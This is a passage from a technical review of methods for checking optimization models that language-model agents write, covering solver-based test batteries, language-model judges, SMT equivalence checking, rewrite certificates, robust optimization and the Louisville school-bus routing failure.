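A model that uses every number in its stated role will provably pass each test. In the direction test, for example, raising an upper limit keeps every old plan feasible, so the best plan can't get worse. A failed test therefore proves that the model doesn't use the numbers as stated, and shows which number to look at.

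No such conclusion follows from a pass, because many wrong models also react in the right direction.

Li and Hai give an example of a faulty model for a bakery chain that can operate up to three depots. They swapped the 190-crate capacity of the depot called Brook with one store's requirement of 110 crates. The swap can be identified because raising the number that should be a capacity made the task impossible, and raising the number that should be a requirement lowered the cost.

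The proofs assume exact optimal values, which the solver may not find for a large routing model. Unfinished runs can still prove a fault. The model fails the direction test if the solver's lower bound on cost with the bigger van is higher than the cost of a plan it found with the smaller one. Comparing the best plans found so far would not prove a fault, because the solver may have searched less well in one of the runs.

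### Why a threshold doesn't work

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system, also uses a solver to test generated models. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100 and measures how much the optimal value changes. If the change is less than 5%, ReLoop treats the corresponding constraint as probably missing and prompts the language model to repair it. If the change is between 5% and 30%, it records the result as uncertain.

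A correct constraint can easily fail this test. In the two-plant model, cutting Plant 1's supply from 20 units to 0.02 raises the cost from 162 to about 174. This 7.4% increase counts as uncertain, even though the model includes the supply constraint. In the bakery example, the threshold test flagged the correct model because the best plan kept one depot closed, so shrinking that depot's capacity changed nothing. Li and Hai prove that every threshold above zero flags some correct models, and that a threshold of zero never flags any model.

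They ran both methods on 326 correct models from NL4OPT. Their re-creation of ReLoop's rule flagged 54.9% of them, and their own battery flagged none. False alarms are harmful because they lead the language model to change a correct constraint.

ReLoop guards against bad repairs by undoing any that change the optimal value by more than 4%. This can also undo a good repair. Adding the missing rule about food and cleaning fluid to the van model would raise the cost by 4.3%, from €46 to €48, so ReLoop would restore the faulty version.

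The number-changing tests raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8% on a set of fairly short problems. On 190 harder retail planning problems, ReLoop as a whole raised its accuracy from 22.6% to 31.1%, but all the gain came from making the language model reason in stages before it wrote code. The optimization models that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote unaided had a feasible solution in 91.1% of these retail problems and the right optimal value in 0.5%.

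The threshold rule caught 86.8% of the constraints that Li and Hai deliberately deleted. ReLoop did much worse in another test. *ORSMT* (2026), which proves whether two formal models agree, reports that ReLoop passed 1,090 of 1,109 generated models that allowed forbidden plans.

### How many errors the battery finds

To measure error detection, Li and Hai made 6,947 faulty models, each with one planted error. They tested each model twice, first with a correct reference model and then without one, as in daily use. The test battery used the reference model only to decide which tests applied.

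| Planted error | Detected with a reference | Detected without |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Constraint points the wrong way | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit ignores changes to its slot | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Cost or profit term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
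| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the reference, the battery detected 56.1% of errors of the five core kinds: wrong direction of optimization, reversed constraint, missing constraint, swapped limits and missing objective term. Going by the table, it detected about 29% without the reference, and a third of those detections were of models that optimize in the wrong direction.

Some tests work only under certain conditions. The crush test, for example, works only on a capacity the task can't do without. Among errors of the five kinds that depend on such conditions, the battery found 70.0% where the conditions held and 23.5% where they didn't. It also caught 40.4% of the faulty models whose optimal value was right, again using the reference.

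A full check took about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds per model on small textbook problems. Each call solves a problem as large as the original, so the same number of calls would take days for a routing model that runs overnight.

The fall from 42.9% to zero for missing constraints matters most to an agent's user. The crush test requires evidence that the task becomes impossible when a capacity is zero. With a reference, the solver could prove this first, and the battery then caught every missing constraint for which such a proof existed. Without a reference, the only source is the generated model, and if it lacks the constraint, it contains no evidence that the task should be impossible.

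### What the tests cannot see

Li and Hai prove that the battery of tests cannot detect some errors. If the agent doubles every cost, all the comparisons still hold. They call this error harmless because the best plan stays the same, although the reported cost would still mislead anyone who compared it with a quote. The tests also miss an unnecessary constraint if it does not affect the optimum in any of them. Without a reference, only the exchange test can find a single number that is off by a constant factor, and it needs two interchangeable items.

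The missing rule in the van example, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, shows another limit. The task says only that food and cleaning fluid may not travel together, so there is no number to change. These are the costs with and without the rule:

| Van capacity | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | €54 | €54 |
| 10 | €48 | €46 |
| 11 | €40 | €40 |

Both columns fall as capacity rises, so both models pass the direction test. An exchange of weights and prices between orders 1 and 2 could in principle distinguish them. The cost in the correct model falls from €48 to €46, because the ban now applies to a different pair of loads, while the cost in the faulty model stays at €46. But the battery requires the cost to stay the same when it swaps interchangeable orders, and all four orders look interchangeable in the faulty model because it lacks the ban, so the faulty model passes.

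The other tests also miss the fault. The faulty model is a correct model of the same task without the rule, and every number in it plays its stated role, so the proof that rules out false alarms also implies that this model passes. Adding a reference wouldn't help the crush test catch the fault, because a courier can take any order, and so a feasible plan exists even when the van has no capacity.

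In the bakery example, a similar rule lets a depot ship only if the company operates it. When Li and Hai deleted this rule for Brook, the optimal cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150. The $610 difference is exactly the cost of operating Brook, so the model's solution used the depot without including that cost. The battery of tests did not detect the error. Comparing the result with the known optimum would reveal it, but a real bakery wouldn't know the optimum.

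Omissions that involve numbers are easier to prevent. In Li and Hai's system, a language model first lists the numbers and their roles, then writes a formal model that can refer to numbers only through this list. An ordinary program checks that every listed value occurs in the text and rejects a formal model that omits any listed value. These checks would catch a van capacity of 9 or 11 before any test ran, since neither number occurs in the task. They would also catch many models with a missing constraint, but not one that lacks the food rule.

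### Testing a rule with a plan that breaks it

Someone who knows the rule can test the model for it directly by forcing orders 2 and 3 onto the van and running the solver to see whether a solution exists. The correct model has no solution with this load, but the faulty one does.

Luo and colleagues do this automatically for routing models. They start from a valid plan and alter it to break exactly one kind of rule, for example by cutting a route's links to the depot so that three customers form a closed loop. They then fix each plan's routes in the generated model, remove the objective and check only whether the model is feasible. If it is feasible with the altered plan, it lacks the broken rule. If it is infeasible with the valid plan, it contains a rule it shouldn't.

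For limits on load or distance, changing the plan may not be enough, because the vans may have room to spare. In one of their examples, moving a customer changes the loads of two vans from 14.5 and 16.1 to 18.0 and 12.6. The test also sets the capacity to 17.48, so the original plan still fits but the new one doesn't.

They used these tests to select training data and compute rewards for a small language model with 8 billion parameters. The trained language model wrote correct optimization models for 93% of the problems in their routing benchmark, 28 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests rely on templates that experts wrote for each kind of routing problem, so a company would need a template for its own rules before it could check a new optimization model this way.

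### When a language model assigns the roles

The battery's guarantee against false alarms depends on the roles being right, and in daily use a language model assigns them. Li and Hai tested this setup with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which both listed the numbers and wrote the formal models. The battery flagged 155 of 562 formal models that had the right optimal value.

They examined all 155 failed tests, using a language model first and then human reviewers for the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest. Five of the tests had found a real misuse of a number. Another 31 models were wrong for a different reason. The remaining 119 models were correct, but the language model had assigned a number the wrong role, for example by labeling the hours needed per item as a total requirement.

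When a number's role contradicts how the formal model uses the number, the role is usually wrong, so Li and Hai added a version that skips tests in such cases. This version reduced the flags on models with the right value from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong models it caught fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. With DeepSeek-V4-flash, a stronger language model, it flagged only one model with the right value on the same benchmark.

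### Adding a language model's judgement

Checking a rule that contains no number requires something that can read the task. The simplest option is to show a language model the task and the formal model and ask whether they match. Li and Hai tried this on 132 faulty and 60 correct formal models. A majority vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 93.2% of the faulty models and 11.7% of the correct ones. The battery flagged 47.7% of the faulty models and none of the correct ones.

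Excluding errors that the battery cannot in principle detect, the two methods together caught 106 of 108 faulty models. Only the judge caught 43 of these, and only the battery caught one. The battery is therefore useful mainly because a failed test proves that the model is faulty. A planner can act on that proof without further review, whereas an error reported by the judge needs checking.

Four other systems use a language model's judgement in more elaborate ways.

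*VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar et al., 2026) uses the solver to create questions that are easy to answer. For each constraint, the solver produces a plan that stays within it, one that just meets it and one that breaks it. A language model reads the original task and writes a short program to determine which of these plans the task allows. The system also hides one value of the optimal plan at a time, such as the total cost, and asks the language model to work it out from the rest. It generates up to ten formal models and keeps the one whose answers agree most often.

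This could catch the missing food rule. If the solver had to fill the van exactly, it would choose orders 2 and 3, the cheapest load of that weight. If the language model applied the rule this time, it would reject a plan that the formal model allows. A missing ban on carrying orders 1 and 2 together would go undetected, because they don't fit in the van together, so no plan that the formal model allows includes both.

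With GPT-4o, VeriSimpl averaged 65.5% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a system that only repaired programs after error messages. When every check agreed, the answer was right 91.5% of the time, but the checks all agreed on only about a third of the correct answers. With DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before answering, the figure was 78.5%.

Abdul Rahman and colleagues trace the wrong answers that passed mainly to misreadings shared by the formal model and the check. In one example, the formal model for a pet-food company left the cost of grain and meat out of the profit. The language model calculated the profit correctly in one run, which exposed the error, but left out the same costs in another, so the wrong model passed.

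The paper's other example is doubtful. A bus service needs 60, 70, 60, 50, 20 and 30 drivers in six four-hour periods, and each driver works two periods in a row. VeriSimpl accepted a model with a minimum of 150 drivers. The paper counts this as an error, but 150 is correct. The second, fourth and sixth periods need 70 + 50 + 30 = 150 drivers, and no driver can work in more than one of them. That many drivers are enough if 45, 25, 35, 15, 15 and 15 of them start in the six periods, in that order. Either the benchmark's stored answer is wrong or the paper describes the case incorrectly.

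*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check both the formal model and its solution. One agent describes the formal model's variables and rules, and another compares this description with one drawn from the original task. A second pair of agents restates the solution in plain words and looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. The system solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier system that relied on prompts alone.

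Unlike the other checks, reading the solution aloud can reveal a rule that nobody wrote down. An agent told that the van will carry food and cleaning fluid together might object, for example. But it might also object to an acceptable load, and no solver can settle the disagreement, because the rule is in neither the task nor the model.

Checks can also catch errors before there is a solution to read. *TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three stages: a list of the task's facts and ambiguities, a formal model, and a program. A language model checks each stage and sends it back for revision if necessary. The list would include the food rule as a fact, so the second check could reveal that the formal model lacks it. If the list omits the rule and the first check misses the omission, the later stages will be based on an incomplete list.

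Fang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. However, the procedure allows only a fixed number of revisions to the list and the formal model, and the last revision goes on to the next stage without another check, even if it is still faulty.

General-purpose language models are not very good at finding such errors in their own work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *SemOPT* that three rounds of self-review corrected 66.7% of the programs that failed to run or had no solution, but only 21.4% of those that ran and solved the wrong problem. They therefore trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to score how well a program matches its task. If the first draft scores too low, the system searches for a better one and can go back and choose different variables instead of only editing equations.

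SemOPT solved 64.3% of the problems in IndustryOR, a benchmark based on industrial cases, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier method. The scoring model is only moderately reliable. It ranks a correct program above an incorrect one from the same benchmark about 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The scoring model also learned partly from value matching. Zhou and colleagues labeled a generated program as correct if its optimal value matched the stored answer, and they acknowledge that this standard can label wrong models as correct. A van model that lacked a ban on orders 1 and 2 would have the right value of €46, so it would have entered the training data labeled as correct. In a separate test on 100 problems, they compared the structure of the generated models with that of reference models and had people review them. SemOPT still did better than the strongest specially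 trained competitor.

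## ORSMT and RPX: proving that two formal models agree

The tests in the previous section solve a model for only a few sets of numbers, so a wrong model can pass all of them. Given a second formal model, a program can prove that the two allow exactly the same plans, or find a plan that only one allows. *ORSMT* (October 2026) compares the two models that an agent usually writes for a task, first in mathematics and then in code. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a checker for models that an agent has rewritten to make them easier to solve.

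### Searching for a plan that only one model accepts

ORSMT relies on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a way of reasoning about logical formulas that contain arithmetic. An SMT solver either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist, unless it runs out of time. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) explains how to prove a claim by asking the solver for a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the claim always holds.

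Take the van model with the correct capacity of 10 and the faulty one with 11. Comparing them takes two queries:

- **Does the first model accept a load that the second rejects?** Such a load would weigh at most 10 and also more than 11, so the solver proves that none exists.
- **Does the second model accept a load that the first rejects?** The solver looks for a load with 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 4x₄ ≤ 11 and 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 4x₄ > 10. Orders 1 and 2 weigh 11, so loading them is a counterexample.

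Neither query involves finding the cheapest load, so they can expose a difference even when both models have the same optimum. They also show the direction of the difference. Since both models use the same costs, the first answer proves that the capacity-11 model is a relaxation of the correct one.

### How ORSMT compares mathematics with code

ORSMT works through these steps:

1. It translates the written mathematics into variables, constraints and an objective, with every decimal stored as an exact fraction.
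2. It runs the agent's program, intercepts the call to the solver and records the model that the program actually built.
3. It pairs the decision variables in the two models by name, index and type. It leaves helper variables unpaired, such as one that records which of two surgeries comes first. A plan counts as allowed if some values of the helper variables make it feasible.
4. It runs the two queries and checks that each model has at least one feasible plan.
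5. It looks for two plans that the objectives rank differently. A separate query compares the costs themselves.

The last query would catch an error that the tests in the previous section miss, in which an agent doubles every cost in the code but not in the mathematics.

When a query finds a counterexample, ORSMT reports the plan and the constraints it breaks. If it can't pair the variables or a query takes too long, it returns "undecided". A positive result is only the SMT solver's verdict. Unlike SCIP, ORSMT produces no proof file that another program could check. As a partial safeguard, the researchers ran many queries through two SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5. The solvers agreed on all 110,366 queries that both decided, but at least one failed to decide another 266,785.

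### Opposite constraints with the same optimum

One test problem is to decide how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. A 14-billion-parameter language model wrote a mathematical formulation that required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. Both formulations have an optimal value of 623, because the best plan is to make 89 trains and nothing else. ReLoop, which tests how a program behaves, accepted the result with full confidence.

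ORSMT found two counterexamples showing that the mathematical model and the code disagree. One plane on its own is feasible only in the mathematical model, and one boat and one train together are feasible only in the code.

ORSMT can repair such a pair by rewriting the code from the mathematics or the mathematics from the code. Here it did both and certified both repaired pairs. At most one of the two pairs can match the task, and the comparison does not show which.

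### More matches than right answers

The main experiment ran six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks. ORSMT proved that the mathematics and code agreed in 7,867 of the 18,204 outputs and differed in 1,905. In most of the others, either the mathematics or the code was missing or unusable.

The share of matching pairs rose after repair in all 72 combinations of benchmark and model size. These are the overall results for the full procedure:

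| Share of outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| Answer is correct | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Both | 25.2% | 40.2% |

The result for the 72 combinations is less impressive than it sounds because most of the new matches came from generating one model from the other without a language model, so the two agree by construction. At that stage, 1,717 of the 15,724 matching pairs had no feasible plan.

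After the full procedure, more than half of the matching pairs still didn't have the right answer. The clearest example is the smallest language model. Reconstruction raised its share of matches from 25.0% to 93.4%, well above the 67.7% that the largest model achieved without repair, but only 23% of its final answers were correct. Adding ORSMT to OptiMind, a stronger modeling system, produced 683 more matches but only 19 more correct answers.

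The comparison also gives some evidence that errors make models too tight more often than too loose. Among 951 mismatched outputs that ORSMT could compare constraint by constraint, the code added a restriction in 546 and omitted one in 415; some did both.

Model size seriously limits what ORSMT can decide. With ten seconds per problem, it decided nearly every case with fewer than 100 constraints, 83% of those with 100 to 999, and only 4 of the 14 with 1,000 or more. Restricting a query to the constraints connected to the claim makes it about 29 times faster on models with 1,000 to 10,000 constraints. On models with more than a million constraints, unrestricted queries decided none of the 20 claims tested.

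### Checking the report and the source text

ORSMT also checks whether the plan that the agent reports fits the model in the code, whether it has the reported cost, and whether any other plan is better by more than a small tolerance. These checks would catch an agent that altered a plan or its cost while retyping the answer.

A separate check compares both models with the task. Each requirement becomes a formula linked to the sentence it comes from, and the SMT solver looks for a plan that a model allows but that breaks the requirement.

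A problem about tour packages shows why this check is necessary. It sets two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. The smallest Qwen model omitted both quality requirements from its mathematics and its code, and omitted one capacity limit from the mathematics only. Restoring that limit made the mathematical and coded models identical, but their optimal plan was to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. Also restoring the quality requirements raised the lowest cost to 16,300.

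Someone still has to turn the sentences into formulas, but ORSMT can take the formulas from a reference model when a benchmark includes one. In a test on 654 pairs, 293 provably met every requirement ORSMT could express, 54 broke an explicit requirement, and 75 broke only conventions that the reference models use to exclude equivalent plans. The other 232 remained undecided.

A dispatcher has no reference model for tomorrow's deliveries. When a task is given only in ordinary text, ORSMT has a language model review the formal model line by line. This can catch errors, but it doesn't prove that the formal model matches the task. The review flagged 410 of 576 models with wrong answers, but also 373 of 876 with correct ones. ORSMT adopted 231 of the resulting revisions, raising the number of correct answers among them from 134 to 174.

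### When a faster model is a different model

The same task can have several correct models, and some are far faster to solve than others. Experts therefore often rewrite a model after testing it, and agents now do this too. A bad rewrite can easily look like a success, because a model that is missing a constraint may be faster to solve and give a lower cost.

Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, found this kind of error in a model for placing UN disaster-relief hubs. The slow version assigns each region to a single hub. The "efficient" version drops the assignment variables, so several hubs can share a region. In their example, one hub delivers for free but takes 2 units of time, another costs 1 and takes no time, and the average delivery time cannot exceed 1. Under the single-hub rule, only the second hub qualifies, at a cost of 1. Without that rule, the two hubs can share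 the region equally, which cuts the cost to 0.5 with an average time of 1.

They also examined 43 constraints that EvoCut, a system based on language models, had proposed to speed up solving. EvoCut had checked on a small set of examples that the constraints didn't change the optimal value, but five of the 43 excluded valid solutions. Three of the five fail only for tours of at most three cities, which are too small to matter much to a freight company. The other two exclude valid solutions to a tiling puzzle on grids as small as three by three.

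FLARE has an agent write a Lean proof that a rewrite is correct for every possible set of data. This suits a model that a company reuses every day with new orders. With Claude Opus 5, FLARE classified all 54 test pairs correctly, averaging about seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that a rewrite is wrong, because a correct rewrite can also be hard to prove. The proof also applies only to the Lean versions of the two models, which the agent itself writes.

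### What RPX proves

RPX checks a single pair of models with specific numbers. Bai and colleagues illustrate it with a route made up of two links. Opening the first link costs 1 and opening the second costs 2. Each can carry two units of freight, and each unit delivered earns 2. Let q be the number of units, and let a and b be 1 if the first and second links are open:

minimize a + 2b − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b

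An agent replaces a and b with a single decision z, which opens both links:

minimize 3z − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2z

In the original model, the company can open the first link and ship nothing. The new model has no equivalent of this wasteful plan, so a test for identical sets of plans would reject it. RPX instead requires that every plan in either model can be converted into a plan in the other that costs no more.

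The certificate contains a recipe for each direction:

- **From the original to the new model:** Keep q. If q = 0, set z = 0, which costs nothing. If q is at least 1, set z = 1. The constraint q ≤ 2a then gives a ≥ ½, so a must be 1, and b must be 1 for the same reason. Both plans cost 3 − 2q.
- **From the new model to the original:** Keep q and set a = b = z. The cost stays the same.

The first recipe converts an original plan into a new-model plan without raising its cost, so if the solver proves that every plan in the new model costs at least B, every original plan does too. The second recipe turns the solver's plan into an original plan that costs no more. A planner can therefore stop the solver early on the new model and still have a valid limit on how far the resulting original plan's cost exceeds the minimum.

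### What the certificate contains and what it costs

For each direction, the certificate gives a formula for every variable and a justification for every limit, whole-number requirement and constraint. It must also show that the cost doesn't rise. RPX itself derives this list of requirements from the two models, so the agent can't leave one out.

Most of the reasoning uses the same kinds of steps as SCIP's certificates: adding inequalities, rounding and splitting into cases. Six further rules cover patterns that would otherwise need too many steps. In one test problem, an agent merged shipments from the same source to different destinations, which reduced the variables from 2,550 to 850. One of the six rules proves that the merged flow can always be split again so that every destination gets its share. RPX checked the whole certificate in 8 milliseconds.

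Bai and colleagues tested RPX on 240 rewritten models, one for each problem in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. It accepted all 240 certificates:

| | Median | 95% of cases at or below | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate size | 8.46 MB | 233 MB | 1,059 MB |
| Time to decode and check | 0.31 s | 10.1 s | 57.8 s |
| Peak memory | 0.07 GiB | 1.11 GiB | 4.16 GiB |

The largest original models had over a million variables. RPX can handle this size because it only checks each step of an argument that the certificate's writer has already found. The reported times exclude writing the certificates, and the tests did not measure whether the new models solve faster. Bai and colleagues prepared the certificates after choosing the rewritten models, so the perfect score doesn't show how often an agent could certify its own rewrite.

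Users have to trust about 3,900 lines of checking code, the libraries it uses, and the program that reads the model files, but not the agent, its solver or the program that assembles the certificate. Nobody has formally verified this code. In tests, RPX rejected 12,544 deliberately faulty certificates and all 240 valid ones when they came with the wrong pair of models.

### Using certified rewrites with an expert's model

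RPX would work well where experts own a core model and agents change it. A rewrite for speed isn't supposed to change the task, so a company could adopt one without human approval if RPX accepts its certificate. An exact solver could then prove a bound for the rewritten model, and the certificate would transfer that bound to the experts' model.

For later edits, the agent should still start from the experts' original model, then rewrite it again and produce a new certificate. Suppose there is no freight tomorrow, but a maintenance crew needs the first link open. Opening that link alone costs 1 in the original model. The rewritten model only allows both links to be opened together, at a cost of 3. Both models were equally good for the old request, but the rewrite removed an option needed for the new request. New data also require a new certificate, and a FLARE proof has the advantage there.

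The solver's plan also has to be converted back before anyone uses it. RPX has no general program for this yet; Bai and colleagues leave it to future work.

They also state that translation from a written description "requires separate validation". If the experts' model lacks the rule about food and cleaning fluid, even a perfect rewrite of that model will lack it. *ORSMT* acknowledges the same limit, that two models can agree and both omit a requirement of the task.

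### Comparing independently written models

Two agents could instead write models separately and then have them compared. This is better than comparing one agent's mathematics with its own code. A disagreement is especially useful because the SMT solver returns a specific plan that only one model allows. The planner can then ask the loading bay staff, for example, whether orders 2 and 3 may travel together, and they can answer without reading either model.

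Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose each task contains one rule that agents may misread, and in only one way. The rule is clear in 80% of tasks, where each agent misreads it 5% of the time, and ambiguous in the other 20%, where each agent misreads it 60% of the time. Within each group of tasks, agents err independently.

Each agent is then wrong in 16% of tasks overall. Both agents tend to fail on the same ambiguous sentences, so 8.9% of the models that agree are wrong. If the agents' mistakes were independent across all tasks, the figure would be only 3.5%. The comparison still helps, but much less than assuming independence would suggest.

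Using language models from different companies may not solve this, as the shared mistake about project durations in ConstraintBench showed. If the task description never mentions the food rule, every agent working from that description will probably leave the rule out, and their formal models will agree. A second formal model is more informative if its author works from another source, such as the company's safety rules or a list of loads that the depot has refused.

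Separately written models are also harder to compare, because one may have a variable for each order and the other a variable for each complete route. ORSMT pairs variables by name and would probably leave such a case undecided. SOVER has a language model propose a mapping between the variables, and an SMT solver then checks the models under it. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal report that SOVER gave correct results for 2,173 of 2,178 linear and mixed-integer pairs. Each pair took seven seconds, of which the SMT check took only 0.03, but they warn that the check could become very slow on industrial models with thousands of variables.

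A wrong mapping can also make a wrong model look right. Suppose orders 2 and 3 have the same weight and courier price, and order 2 has to go on the van. The correct model contains x₂ = 1, but a second agent writes x₃ = 1. If the mapping swaps the two orders, the SMT solver will prove that the models are equivalent, and a dispatcher who follows the second model's labels may send order 2 by courier. Before relying on such a proof, somebody should check that the mapping matches variables that refer to the same order.

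## Plans that satisfy the model and fail in use

The checks described so far compare plans, models and written tasks with one another. None involves weighing the freight or driving the route, so a plan can pass them all and still fail because a number in the task was slightly wrong or because people couldn't carry the plan out.

### Small errors in the data

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved 90 linear programs from the NETLIB test collection with the solver CPLEX, then changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01% to see how small data errors affect optimal solutions. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) reports that in 13 of the problems, the original solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation was over 100% in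 six of those problems and reached 210,000% in PILOT4.

The researchers didn't know which coefficients were uncertain, so they used a rule that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe in *Robust optimization* (2002). They treated a coefficient as exact if it was in an equality constraint or equaled a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. They treated other coefficients, such as 8.598819, as uncertain measurements. By this rule the van's order weights of 6, 5, 5 and 4 would be exact, although round weights on an order form may be the least accurate.

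One constraint in PILOT4, which requires a total of at least 23.4, shows how tiny coefficient errors can cause a large violation. In the optimal solution, one term adds about 104,958 and the others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly the required amount. If every uncertain coefficient is wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the total falls by 105, a shortfall of about 450% of the requirement. (The 2002 article gives the error as 0.01%, but only 0.1% fits these numbers.) With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution broke the constraint half the time, and in 18% of 1,000 trials it fell short by more than 150% of the requirement.

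These percentages look extreme partly because they compare the shortfall with a small requirement. The shortfall is only 0.1% of the amounts added and subtracted. But if the constraint described the stock a depot needs to have left after its deliveries, the depot would run out.

The solution failed half the time because it met the requirement with nothing to spare. Optimal plans usually meet some of their constraints exactly, since unused capacity costs money, and about half of all random errors then push the plan over the limit. A less optimized plan might have had some slack. Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent these failures, because it removes only the solver's tolerances, which are much smaller than these errors.

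It isn't always possible to calculate in advance how much harm a small error can do. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2026) gives an example: minimize −x, subject to 0·x ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The best value is −1, at x = 1. If the true coefficient is −0.000001 instead of 0, the constraint requires x ≤ 0, and the best value is 0. The same happens however small the error is, so no bound that multiplies the error by a number based on the original data can hold in every case. The paper proves its bound under an additional assumption, which this example violates.

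### Robust optimization

Robust optimization looks for a plan that stays feasible for every set of data the planner considers possible. If U is the collection of possible data, the problem becomes:

minimize t, subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b for every (c, A, b) in U

Here t is the highest cost the plan could have with any data in U. The formula seems to need infinitely many constraints, but there is a shortcut when each coefficient has its own range. If aⱼ can be wrong by up to δⱼ in either direction, the constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b becomes:

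a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b

A standard reformulation of the absolute values keeps this constraint linear, so a mixed-integer solver can still handle the robust model, and SCIP can certify its answer.

In the van example, the best load is orders 2 and 3, which weigh exactly 10 units and leave a courier bill of €46. If the recorded weights may be up to 2% too low, this load could weigh 10.2 units and overload the van. The robust constraint uses the highest possible weights:

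1.02 × (6x₁ + 5x₂ + 5x₃ + 4x₄) ≤ 10

The recorded weight can now be at most 9.8. Because the weights are whole numbers, this has the same effect as the mistyped capacity of 9, and the best load is again order 4 with order 2 or 3, at €54.

This protection costs €8, or 17%. Protection against a 0.1% error would cost just as much, because any error can overload a full van. The €54 load, however, stays within the limit until the weights are 11% too low. If the orders could be split, protection against the 2% error would raise the lowest cost by only 94 cents, from €44.80 to €45.74. Like the capacity-9 model, the robust model is a restriction, so €54 is not a lower bound on the real cost.

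Protection worsened the objective much less in the NETLIB problems. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that guarding against errors of 0.1% worsened it by less than 1% in every case. These problems allow fractional solutions, however, so the results are only weak evidence of how much protection would worsen the objective when orders and vans must be whole.

Small errors can also make an optimal solution perform badly in a problem without whole-number variables. In an antenna design from the 2002 article, the aim was to minimize unwanted sensitivity outside the target direction. The ordinary optimum had a calculated level of 0.018, but the level rose to between 97 and 536 when the antenna's actual settings differed from the calculated ones by up to 0.1%. A robust design had a calculated level of 0.110, about six times that of the ordinary optimum, but it stayed near 0.110 despite the errors. The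 data in this example were correct, but small errors in execution have the same effect as errors in the data. A driver who leaves a few minutes late introduces this kind of error.

Assuming the worst value for every coefficient can be too cautious, since independent errors partly cancel. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also describe a smaller margin based on the standard deviation of the total error. Using this margin reduced the antenna's level to 0.065. But the resulting constraint is no longer linear, so SCIP's exact mode can't solve the model directly. The errors also may not be independent. For example, if the depot's scale reads 2% low, every weight is wrong in the same direction and the errors don't cancel.

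The guarantee holds only for data inside U, however large the margin. If the recorded weights leave out the pallets and the real load is 15% heavier, even the robust plan can overload the van. A margin on the weights also does not make up for a missing rule about food and cleaning fluid. Somebody has to choose U, and the solver cannot check that choice.

### The Louisville bus routes

On August 9, 2023, the first day of the school year, school buses in Louisville, Kentucky, ran so late that some students didn't get home until nearly 10 p.m., according to the local television station WDRB. WDRB also reported that the district, Jefferson County Public Schools, then cancelled school for a week. The district had just introduced new start times and bus routes designed with software from AlphaRoute, a routing company.

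The case involved no language model. The district's own review, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, mentions algorithms and mathematical modeling in its account of the routing work but documents no exact solver, dual bound or certificate. The case is therefore not evidence about solvers, but it does show how a computed plan can differ from what happens in operation.

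The district had too few drivers, and a new school-choice plan was about to increase the demand for buses. The district had used 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's plan needed only 567 buses. The district had also asked for later start times for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute recorded the goal as reducing the number of buses and moving certain groups of schools to earlier or later times. Prismatic Services objects that this goal left out crowding and ride length.

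The plan spread most schools over three start times, 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, to reuse each bus more often, and gave 33 schools other times. Most drivers, who had been used to two runs each morning, now had three or more, and a late first run could delay the rest. Prismatic Services estimated that at least 80% of the routes were also different in the afternoon.

AlphaRoute asked the district for the numbers its model needed, then noted different ones:

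| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time per student getting on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes, but already extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

For a hypothetical run with 10 stops and 50 students, the district's figures allow about 18 minutes for the stops, and AlphaRoute's allow about 9. If the district's figures were right, a bus due five minutes before the bell would arrive about four minutes after it. Prismatic Services takes the question marks as a sign that the district didn't know its own figures. Timing a few buses would have provided better figures.

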